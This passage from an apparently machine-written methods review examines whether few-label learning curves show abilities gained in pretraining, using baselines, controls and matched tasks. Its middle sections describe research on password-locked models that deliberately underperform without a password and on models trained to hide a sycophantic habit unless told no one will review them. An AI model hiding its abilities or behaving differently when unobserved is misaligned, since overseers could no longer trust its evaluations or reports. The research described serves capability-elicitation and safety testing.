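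Filtering works best for knowledge with its own vocabulary. Keyword filtering could not remove every opinion from a large collection of web text, so it could not produce the control model in the sentiment example.

### Simple and artificial text

Another option is to pretrain on text with little besides basic language. TinyStories models, for instance, are trained on short stories written in a small child's vocabulary. Donoway and colleagues used one with about a billion weights, alongside Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion.

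A model trained on TinyStories can process simple sentences but has had little chance to learn arithmetic, so it is a closer control for arithmetic than a model with random weights. It is a poor control for sentiment because children's stories are full of happy and sad characters, and the model would learn from them some of what the control should lack. It would also not have learned most of the words that film critics use.

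With artificial text, the experimenter decides exactly what a model could have learned. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) gave code names to 5,175 cities and pretrained small transformers on statements about them, such as the distance between two cities. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. They were then fine-tuned on a new task, which was to find the angle between the line joining one pair of cities and the line joining another pair. In each fine-tuning question, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The main test mixed the two groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct.

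For some models, Yang and Park left out every pretraining statement that linked a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored above 20% on the mixed questions, which is within the range they treat as no generalization. Another 25 runs supplied the missing statements after pretraining, and all stayed in that range. Likewise, a filtered model that learns slowly may be missing knowledge, or its weights may have settled into an arrangement that later training can't easily undo.

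Yang and Park also changed a single part of pretraining. They added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the correct map rather than from a distinct marker for each city. They could run this test because they knew what the correct internal map was, whereas nobody knows this for sentiment in a large language model.

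### Teaching a related skill first

An experimenter can also add knowledge instead of removing it. They take two copies of the same model, teach one a skill that the target task requires, and then fine-tune both on that task. Since the task is the same for both copies, its difficulty can't explain why one needs fewer labels.

Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment of this kind from their companion paper, *Bits That Count*. Teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, turned a task that would have required teaching into one that required only elicitation, and cut what they call information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* concludes from its controlled experiments that prior knowledge causes the difference between the two patterns of excess description length (EDL).

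The factor of 10 to 100 probably isn't a label ratio, because Donoway and colleagues also describe the effect as a shift of more than an order of magnitude in capacity thresholds, the limits in bits per trainable weight. Converting these thresholds into label counts would require knowing how many bits the model absorbs from each label, which changes as it learns. An experimenter who wants a label ratio can get one by plotting both copies' learning curves and comparing how many labels each needs to reach the same performance.

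Pre-teaching also needs a placebo, because lessons in multiplication give a model practice with digits and with stopping after the answer, and either could speed up later learning. The other copy should get equally long lessons in the same format, for example in addition. Multiplication with shuffled answers would match the format even more closely, but training on wrong answers could itself do harm.

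The result measures how much a skill helps a model that already has it, without counting the examples used to teach it. Suppose the lessons take 5,000 examples and reduce the labels needed for the target task from 2,000 to 50. The label ratio is 40, but the pre-taught copy has used 5,050 examples in total. The ratio may also overestimate the benefit of skills learned in pretraining, because a skill practised immediately before the target task may be easier to draw on than one picked up much earlier from scattered web pages.

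### Models with a known hidden ability

The methods so far compare a model that may have an ability with one that probably lacks it. Experimenters also need a positive control, a model that certainly has the ability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A password-locked model answers well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password, to see how many examples would restore the ability.

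| Task | Locked model | Examples needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often 1 |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often 1 |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | A handful, but a gap remained |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Mistral-7B | A few hundred |

On every task except MMLU, 512 examples were not much better than four. No model could learn to program from four examples, so task difficulty doesn't plausibly explain these curves.

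Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because its answers are short. A code example is a page of good work, which is informative and hard to memorize, while an MMLU answer is just a choice among four options.

A rough calculation suggests that memorizing matters more than a shortage of information. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% in its strong mode and 30% in its weak mode. Each labelled question favours the strong mode by a factor of two, so ten questions favour it by about 1,000 to 1. An ideal learner would need a few dozen labels at most, even if it started with a heavy bias towards the weak mode. But gradient descent, which trains the network in small steps, can fit a few dozen short answers while hardly changing how the model answers other questions. When that happens, the labels stop changing the model before it has switched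 modes.

Many few-label experiments use classification tasks with one-word answers, which resemble MMLU much more than coding. Given this result, a model with a slow curve on such a task, say one that needs 300 labels, may still have had the ability all along.

A curve can level off too low even when the model has the ability. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but worse than they were with the password, however many examples they got. The gap on explaining errors probably has a similar cause, since the reference explanations used as examples were worse than the best ones the locked model had learned through reinforcement learning. When the examples came from the strong model itself, performance always returned almost to the level with the password.

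Some of the recovery didn't depend on good examples. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training on examples for one locked ability could also restore another, even one with a different password. As with circuit breaking, if an ability returns after training on examples that could not have taught it, the model must already have had it.

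### Are these abilities too easy to recover?

Abilities hidden by brief fine-tuning may be easy to recover. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers, with 18 million weights, to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned all 32 functions and were then locked, meaning they were trained to show the full ability only when given a password. Others trained on locked data from random weights, so they had never shown the full ability without the password. This second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much.

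If the same factor held for large models, coding and mathematics would still need only a handful of examples, while MMLU could need a thousand or more. This is a guess, because the factor comes from one toy task. Computing a label ratio would also require a model trained only on the weak answers, to measure how many examples it takes to learn the missing functions from scratch.

Greenblatt and colleagues also caution that they trained their strong models specifically for each task before locking them, which probably made the abilities more prominent than naturally hidden ones would be. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's internal activity, enough that simple tools can reveal the subject. Locking is fine-tuning of this kind, so the same bias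 could make a locked ability easier to bring out.

The number of labels needed therefore depends partly on how the experimenter hid the ability, so a good positive control should hide it in several ways. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new way to train models that reveal an ability only when given a password, and used such models to evaluate elicitation techniques.

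A positive control is most useful next to a matched negative one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built such pairs for bad habits instead of abilities. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to show a habit, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, only if the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer, and paired each copy with a control without the habit. They then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of its pair's habit. When they updated only 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden habit learned to show it openly faster than its control in all five pairs.

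Updating too many of the weights closed the gap, because the controls learned the habit just as well. The number of examples was fixed, so these results don't give a label ratio, but few-label experiments could easily run into the same problem. If the training is powerful enough to teach a simple task from the smallest set of labels, the positive and negative controls will look the same. Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviours within one model, but that comparison is weaker because one behaviour may be easier to learn than another.

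### Pretraining runs vary by chance

Two pretraining runs on identical data can produce models that learn very differently, which also complicates all comparisons between separately pretrained models. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models on their city statements, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and 216 showed no generalization. For most of the models they retested, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference.

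Some models pretrained on the full data succeed, and none pretrained without the linking statements do, but it took many runs to show this. With only one model of each kind, an experimenter would probably see both fail and might conclude that the statements made no difference.

Matching the models before fine-tuning doesn't solve this. The tenth of runs with the lowest pretraining loss contained no more good models than a random tenth would. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate a good one's outputs on ordinary pretraining text, and both still failed after fine-tuning. Training them to copy the good model's internal activity raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to 27% and 28%. So a control model can produce the same outputs as the full model and still need a different number of labels, for reasons unrelated to the text the experimenter removed.

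Yang and Park tested the models on a kind of question they had not trained on. On unseen questions of the kind they had trained on, the median model scored 89%, and models that failed the mixed test often did as well as those that passed. A few-label learning curve normally uses test questions of the same kind as the training questions, so it may vary less between runs. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* cites evidence that, on many ordinary tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on the random start, and that larger models succeed more often.

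Starting both models from the same weights isn't enough to remove chance differences between them. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, neither the weights nor the data order alone predicted which combinations would do well. Filtering changes the sequence of text, so a filtered run is in effect a new random draw even if it starts from the same weights.

Suppose that filtering has no effect and that each run has an even chance of acquiring an ability. With one full run and one filtered run, the chance that only the full run acquires it is one in four, and that result would look like an effect of filtering. With three runs of each kind, the permutation test described earlier has 20 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, even if the two groups separate perfectly. With five of each, the lowest is 0.004. Ten pretraining runs are practical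 for models with a few hundred million weights. For larger models, branching from a shared checkpoint takes less compute and should remove some of the chance variation, because both branches start with what the network had already learned.

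## What happens when several baselines are run together?

Running several baselines on the same task can rule out explanations that no single baseline could rule out. But their results can conflict, and some combinations of results support no conclusion about pretraining.

### Eight tasks with several controls

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *oLMpics* to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning by adding several controls to few-label learning curves. They tested three versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on ten times as much text. These models learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so six of the eight tasks are sentences with a blank, which a model can complete without any fine-tuning. The other two are multiple-choice questions that need a new answer layer, so they have no zero-shot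 score.

These are the results for RoBERTa-large, in percent, with the drop in points:

| Task | Example of what the model must work out | Chance | Zero-shot | Weighted score | Baseline's weighted score | Drop without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age comparison | Whether a 21-year-old is younger or older than a 35-year-old | 50 | 98 | 98 | 58 | 51 |
| Object comparison | Whether an airplane is larger or smaller than a house | 50 | 84 | 88 | 57 | 26 |
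| Antonym negation | Whether "not" or "really" fits before "hot" if it was cold | 50 | 75 | 85 | 67 | 21 |
| Always-never | How often a chicken has horns | 20 | 14 | 44 | 46 | 5 |
| Taxonomy conjunction | What a ferry and a floatplane both are | 33 | 45 | 50 | 33 | 3 |
| Multi-hop comparison | Which of three people, listed by age, is oldest | 33 | 29 | 36 | 35 | 2 |
| Property conjunction | What is found at hand and used for writing | 33 | – | 49 | 39 | 4 |
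| Encyclopedic composition | When John Lennon's band formed | 33 | – | 42 | 49 | 2 |

Talmor and colleagues usually fine-tuned on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. On the fill-in tasks, they trained only the network's output layers. Their weighted score averages the seven accuracies, with weights that fall from 0.23 for 62 examples to 0.07 for 4,000. The three smallest training sets account for 60% of the total weight.

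The baseline for those tasks is a small network with one hidden layer. Its input is the first 20 words of each example as GloVe vectors, lists of 50 numbers that summarize which other words each word tends to occur with in a large body of text. The baseline for the multiple-choice tasks is ESIM, a more elaborate network that uses the same kind of vectors. Neither is a from-scratch baseline, because both use pretrained word vectors, and their architectures differ from BERT's. Comparing them with a pretrained transformer can show whether the transformer does better than a simpler learner with pretrained word vectors, but it can't measure the full effect of pretraining.

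### Removing the words

Talmor and colleagues also changed the inputs. Their no-language control removes everything except the blank and the items needed to compute the answer. It reduces an age comparison to "24", a blank and "55", and replaces the answers "older" and "younger" with "blah" and "ya". A milder control keeps the sentence but replaces a few key words, such as "age" and "than", with nonsense. For each control, they averaged the drop in accuracy over the learning curve with the same weights as before, counting any improvement as a drop of zero.

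On age comparison, this control accounts for task difficulty unusually well. Every example uses the same sentence, so removing it takes no useful information from a learner that knows no English, and the baseline's accuracy didn't drop. RoBERTa-large lost 51 points and fell to about chance, so the loss must reflect something it learned in pretraining. Renaming the answers could explain some of the loss, but RoBERTa-large still lost 31 points under the nonsense-word control, which kept "older" and "younger".

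Removing words is less useful when those words determine the label. Without its words, a film review has no sentiment to classify, so any learner would fail. The control suits tasks in which a fixed sentence surrounds a few changing items.

### Three different outcomes

Age comparison gives the clearest result. RoBERTa-large scored 98% before training on any labels, while the baseline started at chance and never exceeded 79%. Fine-tuning used ages from 43 to 120 and the test used ages from 15 to 38, so memorizing pairs of ages could not have helped. RoBERTa-large could evidently compare ages before fine-tuning.

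That ability was narrow, however. When the sentence gave birth years instead of ages, accuracy was 76%. When it asked about birth years but contained numbers that looked like ages, accuracy was 12%, so the model usually treated the numbers as ages despite the wording. The controls established a latent ability to compare typical ages in a familiar kind of sentence, but not a general ability to compare numbers.

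On always-never, the five pretrained models scored between 10% and 22% zero-shot, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 35.5%. With up to 1,000 labels, their best accuracies were between 53% and 57%, and the baseline's was 56%. Removing the language cost them only 3 to 8 points. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models learned the task mostly during fine-tuning. (Their closing summary lists it among RoBERTa-large's successes, which contradicts these results.)

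The matching curves are good evidence that pretraining gave these models no usable advantage over word vectors. The models may still contain the relevant facts. For example, a model might encode the fact that chickens have no horns but fail to connect it with the word "never". The vectors may also contain some of the same facts, in which case pretraining helped both learners.

Property conjunction is the case Talmor and colleagues could not settle. RoBERTa-large eventually reached 87% and the baseline 49%, but their weighted scores were much closer, at 49 and 39. A curve that rises through 33%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 70%, 80% and 87% would produce a weighted score of 49. Such a late rise could mean that the model learned the skill during fine-tuning, or that the new answer layer needed many labels before it could use a skill the model already had. Removing the language lowered performance by only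 4 points.

The small drop is weak evidence against prior knowledge. "Hand" and "writing" suggest a pen even without the rest of the question, but only to a learner that already knows about pens. The concepts in the test questions never appeared as answers in training, so the labels couldn't have taught the model about them directly. RoBERTa-large probably knew many of the facts, but it is unclear whether it could already combine two of them. Training the same network from random weights would show how much of the late rise the labels alone could produce. Training only the answer layer for longer, with the pretrained network frozen, would show whether the network already made the answer easy to read out.

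Later tests on more models didn't resolve such cases. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the tasks on 29 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Almost all failed multi-hop comparison zero-shot, but most reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy after fine-tuning. Lialin and colleagues infer from the zero-shot failures that existing pretraining methods can't teach this kind of skill, but the failures don't show this, because a model can fail zero-shot due to the wording, as Talmor and colleagues warn. The later success doesn't show that the models already had the skill either, since fine-tuning could have taught it.

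### When baselines disagree

A pretrained model can be far ahead of one baseline but not clearly ahead of another. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. The pretrained model REVE distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUC of 0.767. Three copies with random weights averaged 0.574, which suggests a large benefit from pretraining. But a simple classifier using traditional signal measurements reached 0.671, and the uncertainty interval for REVE's lead over it included zero. The random copies were therefore a poor guide to the performance possible without pretraining. On another task in the study, random weights scored higher than pretrained ones, 0.667 to 0.570.

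Fewer labels don't always favour pretrained networks over random ones. Zhang and Bowman found that random networks fell far behind when labels were scarce, but *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which trained small classifiers on frozen networks, reports no such pattern. With all the labels, random weights equalled or beat pretrained weights for three of six models on classifying sleep stages and three of six on recognizing emotions. Cutting the labels to a tenth improved the pretrained model's score relative to the random one by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained model was ahead in only two of those five.

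The study also measured how much the baseline varied by chance. Two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, which makes small gains hard to interpret. *DiffEEG* (2026) reports that pretraining raised the score on a seizure task by 0.028 and lowered scores on two tasks less related to the pretraining data. The pattern suggests a benefit specific to seizures, but without results from repeated seeds, it could be noise.

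Training settings can matter as much as the choice of baseline. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), models learned new mathematical properties from 20 examples each. Pretrained models reached 33.6% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.00001, and randomly initialized ones reached 34.3% with a rate of 0.0003, so pretraining seemed to add nothing. But the pretrained models led by 11.7 points when both used 0.00001, and by 3.0 points when both used 0.0003. The lower rate may have been too low for random weights.

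Running more controls helps only if each one addresses a plausible explanation. *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?* (2026) draws the same lesson from its robot experiments. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trains classifiers on a language model's internal activity, uses two controls that could not replace each other. It shuffles the training labels to check that the pairing of activity with labels matters, and it trains another classifier on short strings of letters from the text to measure how much surface wording can predict.

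One control can also address several explanations at once. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trains a model on another model's word choices. Besides an ordinary shuffle, it uses a rearrangement that keeps the overall set of chosen words, matches the choices on difficulty and changes exactly half of them. With this control, word frequency can't explain a difference in results, and chance can't leave most of the original choices in place.

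### The two-by-two comparison

The most informative combination for few-label claims trains a pretrained network and its random-weight copy on both the real task and a matched synthetic one. These numbers continue the invented sentiment example, this time with a synthetic task that the pretrained model learns from 400 labels:

| Labels needed for 90% accuracy (invented) | Sentiment | Matched synthetic task |
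|---|---|---|
| Same network from random weights | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Pretrained model | 32 | 400 |
| Label ratio | 250 | 20 |

If the 20-fold saving on the unfamiliar task measures the general benefits of pretraining, the remaining factor of 12.5 (250 / 20) comes from whatever helps with sentiment in particular.

Because the tasks match exactly, the two 8,000s cancel, and 12.5 is just 400 divided by 32. The random-weight runs are still needed to show that the tasks match. If the tasks match only roughly, the same runs can be used to correct for the difference.

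If each of the four label counts is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 2.25. The estimate is 12.5, but the true value could easily be 6 or 28. An estimate much closer to 1 would need many repeated runs to confirm.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran an experiment with the same general layout in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They trained image networks from random weights and from weights pretrained on photographs. For the second task, they cut each image into blocks, in some cases as small as a single pixel, and shuffled them. This destroys the shapes that a pretrained network could recognize but keeps the overall mix of colours.

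For photographs and clip art, pretraining's relative advantage in accuracy shrank when the images were shuffled in smaller blocks. One would expect this if much of the advantage came from recognizing shapes. For simple line drawings, the advantage didn't shrink in the same way. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly on shuffled images, while randomly initialized ones slowed down drastically, so some of the benefit didn't come from recognizing shapes. The experiment doesn't give a clean factor like 12.5, because shuffling also made the task harder for the random network, so the tasks weren't matched in difficulty. The study also didn't measure label ratios.

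### Do general benefits help both tasks equally?

The factor of 12.5 depends on an assumption that the experiment can't check: general benefits must reduce the labels needed by the same factor on both tasks. Let *g*_real and *g*_syn be those factors, and let *s* be the further reduction from knowledge specific to the real task. If the model has no specific knowledge of the synthetic task, then

$$\frac{\text{label ratio on real task}}{\text{label ratio on synthetic task}} = \frac{g_{\text{real}} \times s}{g_{\text{syn}}}$$

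This equals *s* only if *g*_real and *g*_syn are equal. In the example, *g*_syn is 20, but *g*_real could be something else:

| General benefits reduce sentiment labels by a factor of | Labels needed with general benefits alone | Factor left for specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 50 |
| 20 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 32 | 1 |

All four rows fit the same measurements. If the last is correct, the model has no special knowledge of sentiment, and general knowledge of English helps more with film reviews than with the synthetic task. This is much less likely if the synthetic task also uses ordinary reviews.

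Pretraining can help one task more than another even when it taught nothing about the answers to either. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026), networks memorized random labels for a set of images faster if they had first memorized unrelated random labels for another set. Practice at memorizing probably helps less on a task that requires finding a rule, so a synthetic task that rewards memorizing could give a misleading estimate of pretraining's general benefits.

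Epidemiologists face the same problem with negative controls, outcomes that the exposure under study can't affect. They sometimes subtract the association found for such an outcome from the association of interest. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, explain that this removes the bias only if it is equally large for both outcomes. Otherwise, the difference between the two biases remains in the result. They suggest that a weak assumption that gives only a range may be better than a strong one that gives an exact number. Here, an experimenter might assume only that general benefits help sentiment at least as much as they help the synthetic task. The factor for specific knowledge is then at most 12.5.

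### Ratios or differences?

When the match is imperfect, the answer depends on whether general benefits divide the number of labels or subtract from it. Suppose the synthetic task needs 4,000 labels from random weights and 200 with pretraining. The ratio is still 20, and the saving is 3,800 labels. If general benefits divide, the sentiment task would need 8,000 ÷ 20 = 400 labels without specific knowledge, which again leaves a factor of 12.5 for specific knowledge to explain. If they subtract, it would need 8,000 − 3,800 = 4,200 labels, which leaves a factor of 131.

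Subtraction is plausible. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, after a warm-up period, each pretraining pass through the data saved about one pass in fine-tuning. The saving was a fixed amount rather than a fixed factor, though it was in training time, not labels.

With an exact match at 8,000, both calculations give 400, so the choice between them no longer matters. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove a general version of this for difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how much two groups changed and assumes they would have changed equally without the treatment. In the two-by-two comparison, the tasks are the groups and specific knowledge is the treatment. The assumption holds on every scale essentially only if the groups would have been alike throughout without the treatment, if neither would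 have changed, or if they are a mixture of these cases. Matching the tasks from random weights meets only part of the first condition. The tasks must also need equally many labels after general pretraining, which is again the assumption about equal benefits.

Accuracy differences can give very different answers even with an exact match. These invented curves are consistent with the label counts in the two-by-two table:

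| Accuracy (%) by number of labels | 32 | 400 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, pretrained | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Synthetic task, pretrained | 60 | 90 | 96 |
| Either task, random weights | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Gain on sentiment minus gain on synthetic task | 30 | 5 | 0 |

Specific knowledge seems to add 30 points, 5 points or nothing, depending on the column. At 8,000 labels, an experimenter might conclude that pretraining taught the model nothing special about sentiment, even though the pretrained model needed 12.5 times fewer labels to reach 90%.

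The order of real tasks can also depend on whether improvement over a baseline is measured by accuracy or codelength. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* compares ELMo with a version that keeps its trained word vectors but has random weights above them. On the first layer, training those weights raised accuracy by 2.1 points for parts of speech and 6.1 points for relations between nouns, but it cut the prequential codelength by 35% for parts of speech and only 25% for relations. The paper uses a control task only on the trained ELMo, so its results can't show whether training changed how easily a classifier memorizes words.

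### What each pattern of results permits

This table assumes that the experimenter tuned every learner fairly and repeated the runs often enough to rule out chance.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model needs far fewer labels than the best of several learners without pretraining | Pretraining helped, but the benefit may be general |
| A simple learner without pretraining needs as few labels as the pretrained model | The task is easy, so the steep curve is no evidence of prior ability |
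| The pretrained model beats its random-weight copy but not a simple learner | The copy is too weak a baseline to show that the task needs pretraining |
| Zero-shot accuracy is high, and removing the sentence hurts the pretrained model but not the baseline | The model already had the ability, at least for inputs like these |
| Average accuracy stays above chance with shuffled labels, after checks for leaks and scoring errors | The model already connected inputs with labels |
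| The label ratio is large on the real task and much smaller on a varied family of matched tasks | Pretraining probably taught something specific to the real task, but the size of its effect depends on the assumption of equal general benefits |
| The label ratio is equally large on the real and matched tasks | General benefits could explain the whole gain |
| The pretrained model and the baseline have the same curve, well below human accuracy | Pretraining gave no usable advantage over that baseline; the model may still know the relevant facts |
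| The pretrained model rises late to a high score, the baseline stays low, and there is no zero-shot score | Pretraining helped, but the ability may have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Real labels work, shuffled labels give chance accuracy, and selectivity is high | None about pretraining, because an easy task learned from scratch gives the same results |
| The pretrained model does well with 32 labels, and the random-weight network is at chance without a run on more labels | None about task difficulty |
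| Every learner stays near chance | None about prior ability, because the labels may be too few to bring it out |
| The pretrained model's lead disappears under another reasonable way of tuning both learners | None until the experimenter settles how to tune them |
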